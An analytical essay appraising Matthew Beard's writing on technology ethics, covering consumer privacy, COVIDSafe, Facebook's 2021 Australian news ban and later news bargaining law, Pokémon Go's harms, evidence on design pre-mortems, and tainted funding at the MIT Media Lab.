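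Convenience doesn't fully explain why people stay either. Joseph Turow and colleagues surveyed 1,506 American adults for *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015) and found that 58% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had accepted that they had little. These people sound resigned rather than seduced. Doteveryone's *Stop talking about Uber. Start talking about Apple* (2017) likewise attributes most of people's everyday trust in technology to how inextricable it is from their lives.

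Beard also tells companies that relying on convenience is bad for business because it leaves them with fickle customers. Facebook's growth suggests otherwise, as its daily users rose from 1.52 billion at the end of 2018, the year of the survey and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, to 2.11 billion at the end of 2023. Beard seems to have changed his mind in *Who's to blame for Facebook's news ban?* (2021), where he writes that technology companies like Facebook "don't need to be trusted because what they're selling is so desirable".

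### Does friction help?

Beard's remedy is *friction*, a step in a product that slows people down and gives them time to think. He argues that people can't form a considered judgement about a company during a seamless experience, so a company that wants genuine trust has to interrupt it. Twitter's prompt to read an article before sharing it supports his argument. But he says little about what the interruption should contain, and research on cookie notices suggests that the content matters more than the interruption itself.

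Midas Nouwens and colleagues tested eight common consent notice designs on 40 people in a field experiment for *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020). Some notices were banners that people could ignore, and others were barriers that blocked the page until people answered. The barriers had no effect on people's choices, which suggests that slowing people down is not enough to change what they choose. Moving the "reject" button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

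Forty people is a small sample, but the results make sense. A barrier gives people time without giving them anything to think about, and most of them just want to reach the page. The hidden button is also friction, and it benefits the company by making refusing harder than agreeing. Nouwens and colleagues also examined 680 notices on popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimum requirements they had drawn from European law. So companies were already adding friction where it benefited them. Beard's advice would be better if he asked for refusing to be as easy as accepting, and for friction only when people are about to give something away.

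### Data for the state

Beard seems to have said little in public about government surveillance. The dissidents in the FaceApp article are hypothetical. His main comments on a real case are about COVIDSafe, the contact-tracing app the Australian government launched in April 2020, and appeared in *COVID-19 and the privacy problem*, a feature in the marketing magazine CMO. The reporter, not Beard, also mentions Australia's metadata laws and a proposed facial recognition database.

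He told the magazine that people sometimes have to set aside convenience and self-interest for the group, and that "that's what it means to be a citizen". But he criticised the government for asking people whether they were willing to help without telling them enough to decide, and for promoting the app as being like sunscreen, as though it could prevent infection. He wanted everyone to have a good reason for using the app or refusing it.

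A contact-tracing app is almost the reverse of FaceApp, because each new user makes it more useful to the others. It can record an encounter only if both people have it. If 30% of the population carries the app and people mix at random, it can record 9% of encounters (0.3 × 0.3). At 40%, the government's early target, it can record 16%. This is a better argument for joining in than any in the FaceApp article for staying out. In the Medical Journal of Australia, Coghlan, Cheong and Coghlan go further than Beard and say that people may be morally required to support even an ethically flawed tracing scheme. They add that citizens face harder decisions when their government acts without enough transparency.

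However, the duty depends on the app working. In *Opt-in didn't work for digital contact tracing in Australia*, Lodders and Paterson (2020) judged that the voluntary approach had failed by October 2020, but they didn't think this yet justified enrolling people automatically. Beard was right to object to comparing the app to sunscreen. When the government closed it in August 2022, the health minister said it had cost A$21 million and had found only two infected people whom human tracers had missed.

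He also rejected a popular argument for the app, that Google and Apple already know everything about us. He told CMO that what people give up as consumers is a separate question from what they give their government as citizens. The distinction is sensible as ethics, but data people give to companies can reach governments. Clearview's customers were police forces, and its photographs came from people who had posted them for their friends. Beard's own story about the dissidents also depends on consumer data reaching the state.

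In the same feature, David Vaile, chair of the Australian Privacy Foundation, complained that Australians couldn't sue over breaches of privacy, although five reviews had recommended letting them. Since June 2025 they have been able to sue over serious breaches. This right helps somebody in Beard's position more than a duty to refuse the app, because it doesn't require them to foresee what a company will do.

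### The Facebook news ban

In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia to protest the News Media Bargaining Code, a law to make platforms negotiate payments to publishers. A few days later it agreed to restore news, after the government offered it more time and a way to avoid the code by striking private deals. Parliament passed the code on 25 February, according to *The meaning of Facebook's (brief) Australia news ban* (Zappone, 2021). Beard's article came out the same day.

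Facebook's main defence was that publishers chose to post their stories there, whereas Google's search engine displayed news without publishers requesting it. Beard accepts part of this, but notes that Facebook also showed headlines and previews whenever anyone shared a link. His better reply is that publishers had to go where their readers were, so using Facebook was voluntary only in the way that owning a smartphone or inviting your boss to your wedding is.

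He then argues that Facebook cultivated this dependence. It encouraged publishers to move into video, and many cut their writing staff to do so, before it emerged that Facebook had overstated how much people watched. Beard calls this "a self-serving deception". Facebook admitted in 2016 that it had inflated average viewing times, and it later paid US$40 million to settle a lawsuit by advertisers. But it denied wrongdoing, and the lawsuit never established the deception that Beard states as fact.

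Beard argues that Facebook may still have duties to those who depend on it even if it deceived no one and became indispensable by accident. The French theorist Paul Virilio wrote that whoever invents the ship also invents the shipwreck, and Beard adds that the inventor may then have to stop people from drowning. Mark Zuckerberg had already accepted responsibility for fake news and election interference, which he hadn't intended either, so Beard can't see why publishers' dependence should be different. Beard also holds the publishers responsible. They made their own Faustian pact, adopting Facebook's preference for speed and virality in return for clicks, and he thinks this makes their complaints about democracy hard to accept.

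Beard mainly argues that both sides had forgotten the public. He uses the idea of a *social licence*, a community's permission for an institution to hold power in return for contributing to the common good. News organisations have to earn this licence, at least in principle, and people would be outraged if they stopped reporting for a fortnight to protest against a law. Facebook had done something similar with "all power, no permission".

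Beard leaves out the best evidence for this, which is that the ban also removed pages that had nothing to do with the dispute. Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group, lost its content overnight, as did hundreds of charities, unions and community groups. The ban also affected health departments during a pandemic. In 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported whistleblowers' claims that Facebook had deliberately blocked too much to gain leverage. The company said it was a mistake. Whether or not it was deliberate, the people who lost information weren't parties to the negotiation.

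### Can people simply leave?

Beard ends by advising readers to use the licence they do have with Facebook, which is their own account. "Denying your data is the best weapon you've got," he writes, and he suggests they decide when they would use it. But he has just explained that publishers couldn't afford to leave, and many users would also find it hard. Someone whose school, sports club and relatives all organise through Facebook would give up a lot by quitting, with little effect on a company that has billions of users.

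Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured this in dollars in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), a study of more than 1,000 American university students. On average, the students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers offered to deactivate the accounts of students across the university, the average student would have paid $28 to lose TikTok and $10 to lose Instagram. Many students used the apps mainly because others did. Following Beard's advice would mean each of them giving something up first, with no assurance that anyone else will follow.

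Quitting also has a downside for democracy. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to leave for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left became slightly happier but knew less about the news. Even large customers have struggled to hurt the company. More than 1,000 advertisers joined a boycott over hate speech in July 2020, but Facebook's revenue for that quarter still rose by 22%. By Nefsky's test, leaving helps only if enough others might leave too, so Beard would have done better to recommend an organised walkout with a set date and a specific demand.

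### Paying for news since 2021

Facebook's right to remove news was the weak point of the 2021 code. The code led to deals worth a reported A$200 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, but Facebook's parent company, Meta, declined to renew them in 2024. According to The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy*, Meta said that people don't come to Facebook for news. Google renewed many of its agreements. The government could do little about Meta's refusal, because a platform could escape the code by dropping news altogether, as Meta had already done in Canada.

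On 20 August 2026 Parliament passed a replacement, the News Bargaining Incentive. Large social media and search companies now face a 2.75% charge on their Australian digital advertising revenue if it exceeds A$250 million (JWS, *Changes to Australia’s news media bargaining laws*, 2026). They can reduce the charge by paying news businesses, if they make deals with at least eight. Payments to large publishers count at 150% of their value, and payments to small and medium ones at 200%. A platform with A$4 billion in advertising revenue would therefore owe A$110 million, but could clear this with deals worth about A$73 million with large publishers or A$55 million with small ones. No single agreement can cover more than a quarter of the charge (Fahey, *Australia passes law to levy tech giants that fail to pay*).

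The charge applies whether or not a platform carries news, so Facebook can't respond by blocking news, as it did in 2021. In an interview with Treasury Ministers (2026), Assistant Treasurer Daniel Mulino said that big technology companies should compensate news producers if they are using news. That doesn't explain why a platform that carries no news still has to pay. The charge fits Beard's idea of a social licence better, since it is easier to defend as something a powerful company owes the community in which it makes its money.

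Meta has repeated the argument that Beard examined, saying that publishers share their content voluntarily because they benefit from it (AdNews, *Meta argues the NBI will leave Australian journalism dependent on its revenue*, 2026). It also says that the news bargaining charge breaches Australia's free trade agreement with the United States (Constantin, *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*, 2026). Some US Republicans have called for retaliation.

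A more serious objection to the 2021 code was that it served incumbents. The Bennett School (2021) at Cambridge complained that it moved money from Facebook and Google to large media companies, above all News Corp, when a real tax could have paid for local papers and new ventures. The new law partly addresses this objection. Julie Eisenberg (2026) explains in an analysis for the University of Technology Sydney that any charge the platforms pay goes into a fund, which the government will share out according to how many editorial workers each applicant employs. Presenters and opinion writers don't count, and recipients have to maintain their staff numbers for the following year. Ten per cent goes to very small publishers and the national newswire. The fund pays for reporters instead of clicks, which is close to what Beard wanted when he asked publishers to bargain for the public's benefit.

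However, the fund receives money only if the platforms choose to pay the charge. If they make enough deals, the fund could be empty, and they will again have decided which publishers to support. Eisenberg concludes that "the power hasn't really shifted". The Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament* states that deals count only if a company finalises them before its reporting year ends, which gives Meta and Google until 31 December to reduce what they owe for 2026.

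## What does he ask of those who design, fund and regulate technology?

Users rarely know how an app works or who paid for it, so Beard's advice to designers and funders may do more good than his advice to delete an account. He gives most of it in *The new rules of ethical design in tech*, where he warns software teams that even a fun, harmless-looking product probably has ethical problems they have missed. His example, also used in his Las Vegas talk, is Pokémon Go, a 2016 phone game that sends players around their neighbourhoods to catch cartoon creatures. He says it distracted drivers, led players to dangerous places, disrupted public infrastructure, included sites without permission, left out rural neighbourhoods and put creatures where they caused offence, such as a poison gas Pokémon in the Holocaust Museum in Washington.

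Two of Beard's details are doubtful. He says Pokémon Go had made a profit of $3 billion by the end of 2018, but the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that players' total spending reached that figure only in 2019. The Holocaust Museum did object to people playing there, but the story of a poison gas Pokémon appearing there comes from an online picture that reporters couldn't verify.

Beard tells designers that Pokémon Go's harms kept it from being the best game it could be, because nothing can be great unless it is good. This confuses a good game with a morally good one. Players gathered in a park at midnight may keep the neighbours awake without spoiling their own game, so a company that cares only about its players has no reason to prevent the noise.

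### Five practices and one game

Beard recommends starting with an *ethical pre-mortem*, in which a team imagines before launch that its product has failed ethically and works back to the causes. His questions, borrowed from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, are how the project could fail, which combination of causes is most likely, what blind spots would lead to the failure, why the team would fail to act or choose wrongly, and what safeguards would reduce the risk. A pre-mortem on Niantic's game, which people play outdoors while looking at a phone, would probably have turned up both the car crashes and the dangerous places. But Niantic had evidently thought of accidents already, because the game opened with a warning to stay aware of one's surroundings, so the useful question would have been why the team would fail to act.

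The crashes also show why Beard wants teams to ask what a design encourages its users to do. He compares users to toddlers, who don't know what a toymaker intended and try whatever the toy lets them do. Niantic warned people to be careful, but a driver could still collect free items by passing a PokéStop, one of the real-world landmarks on the game's map. For *Death by Pokémon GO*, Mara Faccio and John McConnell studied police reports from one Indiana county. They found that crashes increased disproportionately near PokéStops, compared with the game's "gyms", which people can't use while driving. They estimated the cost to the county, including two deaths, at $5.2 million to $25.5 million over 148 days. A team that had asked what a PokéStop encourages a driver to do might have disabled it at driving speed.

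The "Death Star" question comes from a Star Wars novel in which the Empire builds its giant weapon by having experts work on small projects in isolation, so that only a few managers know about the weapon. Beard asks team members what they are really helping to build, and whether their part creates risks or has a second, harmful use. Niantic's developers would probably have noticed the offensive locations if they had asked this. The company took many of its sites from an earlier game, Ingress, whose players had nominated local landmarks. A memorial on a map and a cartoon creature that emits gas are each harmless alone, so somebody had to consider them together. Asking about harmful uses might also have helped the developers foresee that armed robbers would use the game to find victims, as police in O'Fallon, Missouri, reported within days of the launch.

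In *ethical red teaming*, people try to prove their colleagues wrong in thinking a product is great. Beard wants them to look for bad trade-offs, ask whether the project should exist at all, and consider a wider range of possible users. That last step would probably have exposed the missing neighbourhoods, since places with few Ingress players had few nominated landmarks. The Urban Institute counted an average of 55 Ingress sites in Washington's majority-white neighbourhoods and 19 in its majority-Black ones, so the problem was also urban, though Beard suggests it was only rural. But a red team that thinks only about users could still overlook the residents of Rhodes, a Sydney suburb where hundreds of players gathered in a small park at night.

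Finally, Beard asks designers to show their work by publishing a product's limits, its trade-offs and the risk of misuse. He remembers school maths tests that gave one mark for the right answer and three for the working. Of the five practices, this is the most likely to have dealt with consent, because Niantic would have had to explain in public why it could send strangers to a place without asking anyone there. But it works only if outsiders read the explanation and the company cares what they think. Homeowners sued Niantic, which agreed in a 2019 settlement to try to resolve complaints about sites near private homes within 15 days.

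### Do such exercises work?

Matching a practice to a harm is easy once the harm is known. Beard offers no evidence that teams using his practices find problems in advance, but researchers have tested some of these practices, especially the pre-mortem.

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the pre-mortem in a 2007 article that cites a single study, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that the study found only that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who imagined that it might. Nobody assessed whether the reasons were good. A longer list may help a team, but it could also hide a serious risk among trivial ones.

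Later experiments are more encouraging. Collins describes one from 2016 in which 101 experienced managers and engineers, working in small teams, had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Expert judges scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Teams that did a pre-mortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed, and they were better at spotting the rare disasters that planners had missed in the real case. This is fairly close to what Beard wants, although a faulty torpedo is a technical problem that everyone would have agreed was a failure.

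Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, report a side effect that should worry Beard more. In four studies, 2,345 participants made predictions about basketball or fantasy football, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who did a pre-mortem became less overconfident, but they also blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely than other participants to do anything to improve their results. A design team with the same habit would blame its imagined scandal on careless users, which is the excuse Beard rejected when he denied that technology is neutral. Vallor's wording may help, since she asks why "we" would fail to act, but nobody seems to have tested this.

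In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short dilemmas, most drawn from real questions programmers had posted online. About half the participants first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. The rest read only that their fictional employer had strong ethical standards. The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. The experiment could have missed a small effect, and it tested a single reading of a code, not years of working under one. Still, the result is evidence against expecting a document like *Ethical by Design* to change decisions by itself, and it supports Beard's move from principles to exercises.

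McNamara and colleagues did notice one difference, on a dilemma that resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cheated emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software, while some of the other students had. Students who follow such news may be more scrupulous, so this doesn't prove that the story changed anyone's mind.

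Recent research suggests that Beard's habit of teaching through Pokémon Go and the Death Star may be more useful than his checklists. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed a technology organisation whose staff largely ignored its templates for responsible AI. One team filled them in after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied. The researchers then used a language model to generate vivid stories of unexpected harm. In one, an AI maintenance system detects that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift and keeps delaying repairs, until the disabled employee who depends on it is trapped for hours. In a study of 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read duller ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans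 Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) also reports that storytelling helped people anticipate harms.

These studies all measure what people notice or say they would do, and none follows a product through to launch to see whether it hurt fewer people. Such evidence is scarce throughout the field. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found only two controlled experiments. They report that companies have become more aware of the issues and use more toolkits and guidelines, but that staff still lack training and support from their organisations. Beard had complained about this lack of support in 2019, when he was amazed at how many organisations paid for wellbeing days but had never spent money on ethics.

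Beard's practices assume that the people taking part made the design decisions, but coding agents now make some of them. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) raises the open question of whether developers who rely on agents become less likely to notice ethical issues. Relying on agents also makes the Death Star question harder to answer, because a developer may not know what the agent decided. *AI LEGO* (Wu et al., 2025) describes a tool that may help by setting out an AI system's design choices early on, so that colleagues without AI expertise can look for harmful ones.

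### Who pays?

Shortly before the design article, Beard argued that technology ethics needs something like a supply chain analysis, which would examine who builds a system, why they build it and who benefits, as well as any harms in the product. Joi Ito had just resigned as director of the MIT Media Lab after the New Yorker reported that he had taken money from Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender, and hidden its source. *Ethical by Design* had already called for the owner of any device to have access to its complete history, including who designed and made it. Beard added that people may also need to know who funded it.

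Beard writes that Ito accepted $7.5 million in anonymous funding from Epstein. This misreads the New Yorker, which reported that Epstein was credited with *securing* at least $7.5 million from other people, $2 million from Bill Gates and $5.5 million from the investor Leon Black. Gates's spokesman denied that Epstein had directed any of his giving. MIT's January 2020 review found that Epstein himself had given the whole university $850,000, including $525,000 to the Media Lab. The review came out after Beard's article, but the New Yorker had already distinguished between giving money and securing it. Beard's argument doesn't depend on the amount, though the smaller figure makes it harder to say that Epstein paid for the lab's technology. The review also found that three MIT vice-presidents knew about the donations and allowed them, so the fault went well beyond the lab's director.

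The journalist Kelsey Piper summed up the usual defence of such gifts by asking whether one would rather Epstein or a scientist had $5 million. Beard, like Piper, thinks this defence misses something, and he compares the donation to coffee grown by slaves. But buying the coffee gives the slaveholder money, while accepting a donation leaves the donor with less. Beard's stronger argument is that the money raised Epstein's standing. A donor can gain respectability and access, and both were dangerous for a man like Epstein to have.

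The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, a friend of Ito's, argued in 2019 that this is a reason to keep such gifts anonymous, since a secret donor can't use them to improve his public image. Lessig still thought it was wrong to take Epstein's money, because the secret was likely to come out and that would hurt victims. Secrecy also didn't deny Epstein access to MIT, whose review found that he visited the campus at least nine times between 2013 and 2017. Tainted money might do good if the donor got nothing in return, but donors of this kind usually give because they get something back.

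Beard's other argument is about fairness. Many ethicists hold that an algorithm that benefits people 95% of the time can still be unacceptable if the people in the other 5% of cases all have disabilities or belong to some other disadvantaged group. Beard applies this to the Media Lab, arguing that it is unacceptable for survivors of sexual violence to bear the moral burden of Epstein's funding, for instance by riding in a driverless car that his money helped to develop.

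The principle is a good one, and it works against anyone who defends a product by its average results. Suppose a screening tool gives the right answer for 95 of every 100 job applicants, and the five it wrongly rejects all use wheelchairs. The average is excellent, but the tool shuts out a whole group. The driverless car is a less convincing case. The rejected applicants lose a job whether or not they know why, but it is hard to say what a survivor loses by riding in a car if she never learns how it was funded. If she does find out, the injury is real, but most of the blame belongs to whoever took the money and concealed it.

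Beard writes in the article that "the kind of ethics that gets paid gets made". He observes that many groups were rushing to publish AI ethics guides, some to solve problems and others to have something to sell. He includes The Ethics Centre among those producing guides but does not say which motive it had. The Centre relies on donations and consulting. It offers *Ethical by Design* free, and the report helps to advertise its consulting. Atlassian commissioned his article on design and hosted his talk. His article on Facebook's news ban, which considers whether Facebook should pay news publishers, ends with a note that the Copyright Agency's Cultural Fund supported the project. The Copyright Agency collects licence fees for publishers, including news publishers.

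By the standard he set for MIT, this funding is mostly respectable, because both articles name the organisation that paid. The Facebook article also criticises publishers severely. The Atlassian article is more open to suspicion. It finds fault with Pokémon Go and social media but doesn't discuss Atlassian's own Jira, which managers can use to track their staff's tasks. Beard's worry about seeing people as things to measure and control would have applied well to Jira. There is no sign that Atlassian asked him to avoid Jira, but funding can influence writing about ethics without any such request, since a writer who wants another commission will tend to choose examples from elsewhere.

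The Ethics Centre says its 2026 principles for AI will form the basis of its advice to organisations adopting the technology. According to the Centre's *The question AI can't answer for us* (2026), the principles keep "ought before can" and the 2018 report's concern with dignity, foreseeable harm and genuine purpose, and add AI's environmental impact, the hidden labour of data annotators and the risks of synthetic content. The Centre's page for the new report names only Aubrey Blanche as an author, so Beard probably had no part in it.

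### Why he still wants laws

Beard noticed that much of the talk about technology ethics in 2019 was hostile to regulation because companies hoped good behaviour would let them regulate themselves. He rejects this view in the Atlassian article. Ethics can improve people's judgement and help them explain why something is wrong, he writes, but people also need "something to rely on if they're the least powerful person in the room". He suggests asking any company that claims to take ethics seriously how much restraint it will accept, and whether it would sack its best performer for misconduct. He had been blunter that July on the RoboEthics panel at Sydney Town Hall. According to the UNSW Centre for Ideas, he told the audience not to believe people in tech who say ethics makes laws unnecessary.

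Beard wants laws because of the people a company might hurt. Toby Walsh, who hosted the panel, gave a different reason. He had friends in technology companies who would welcome more regulation because they were in a race to the bottom and didn't want to be. Such companies would behave better if their rivals had to do the same. Walsh's point also helps with a weakness in Beard's advice. Beard warns companies not to adopt ethics for profit, because they would drop it as soon as something else paid better. But a company that follows this advice may lose customers to one that doesn't, unless a law binds both.

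It is harder to say what the law should require. Beard and Longstaff left open which of their principles should be compulsory. The Ethics Centre has since proposed that governments use the whole framework to guide AI regulation, but some of it would make poor law. One developer told Nahar and colleagues that she would use the ethics templates only if someone made her. A legal duty to hold pre-mortems would probably lead to many more forms being filled in after the fact. Laws that forbid particular harms or require companies to disclose particular facts are easier to enforce, and they leave designers free to decide how to comply.

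Australia has moved towards laws of this kind after considering broader rules. The Australian Government published the voluntary *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* in 2019. In 2024 it proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but in its National AI Plan of December 2025 it set them aside in favour of existing laws, voluntary guidance and a new AI Safety Institute. Binding rules have addressed one problem at a time, such as sexual deepfakes.

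Voluntary guidance fails Beard's test because a person denied a loan by a bank's software can't sue the bank for ignoring the guidance. She may be able to use discrimination law, but first she has to find out that software was involved. A change to the Privacy Act should help a little. From 10 December 2026, organisations will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs, and what personal information the programs use. This turns part of Beard's advice about showing one's work into law. But few people read privacy policies, and the change doesn't entitle her to an explanation of why she was refused.
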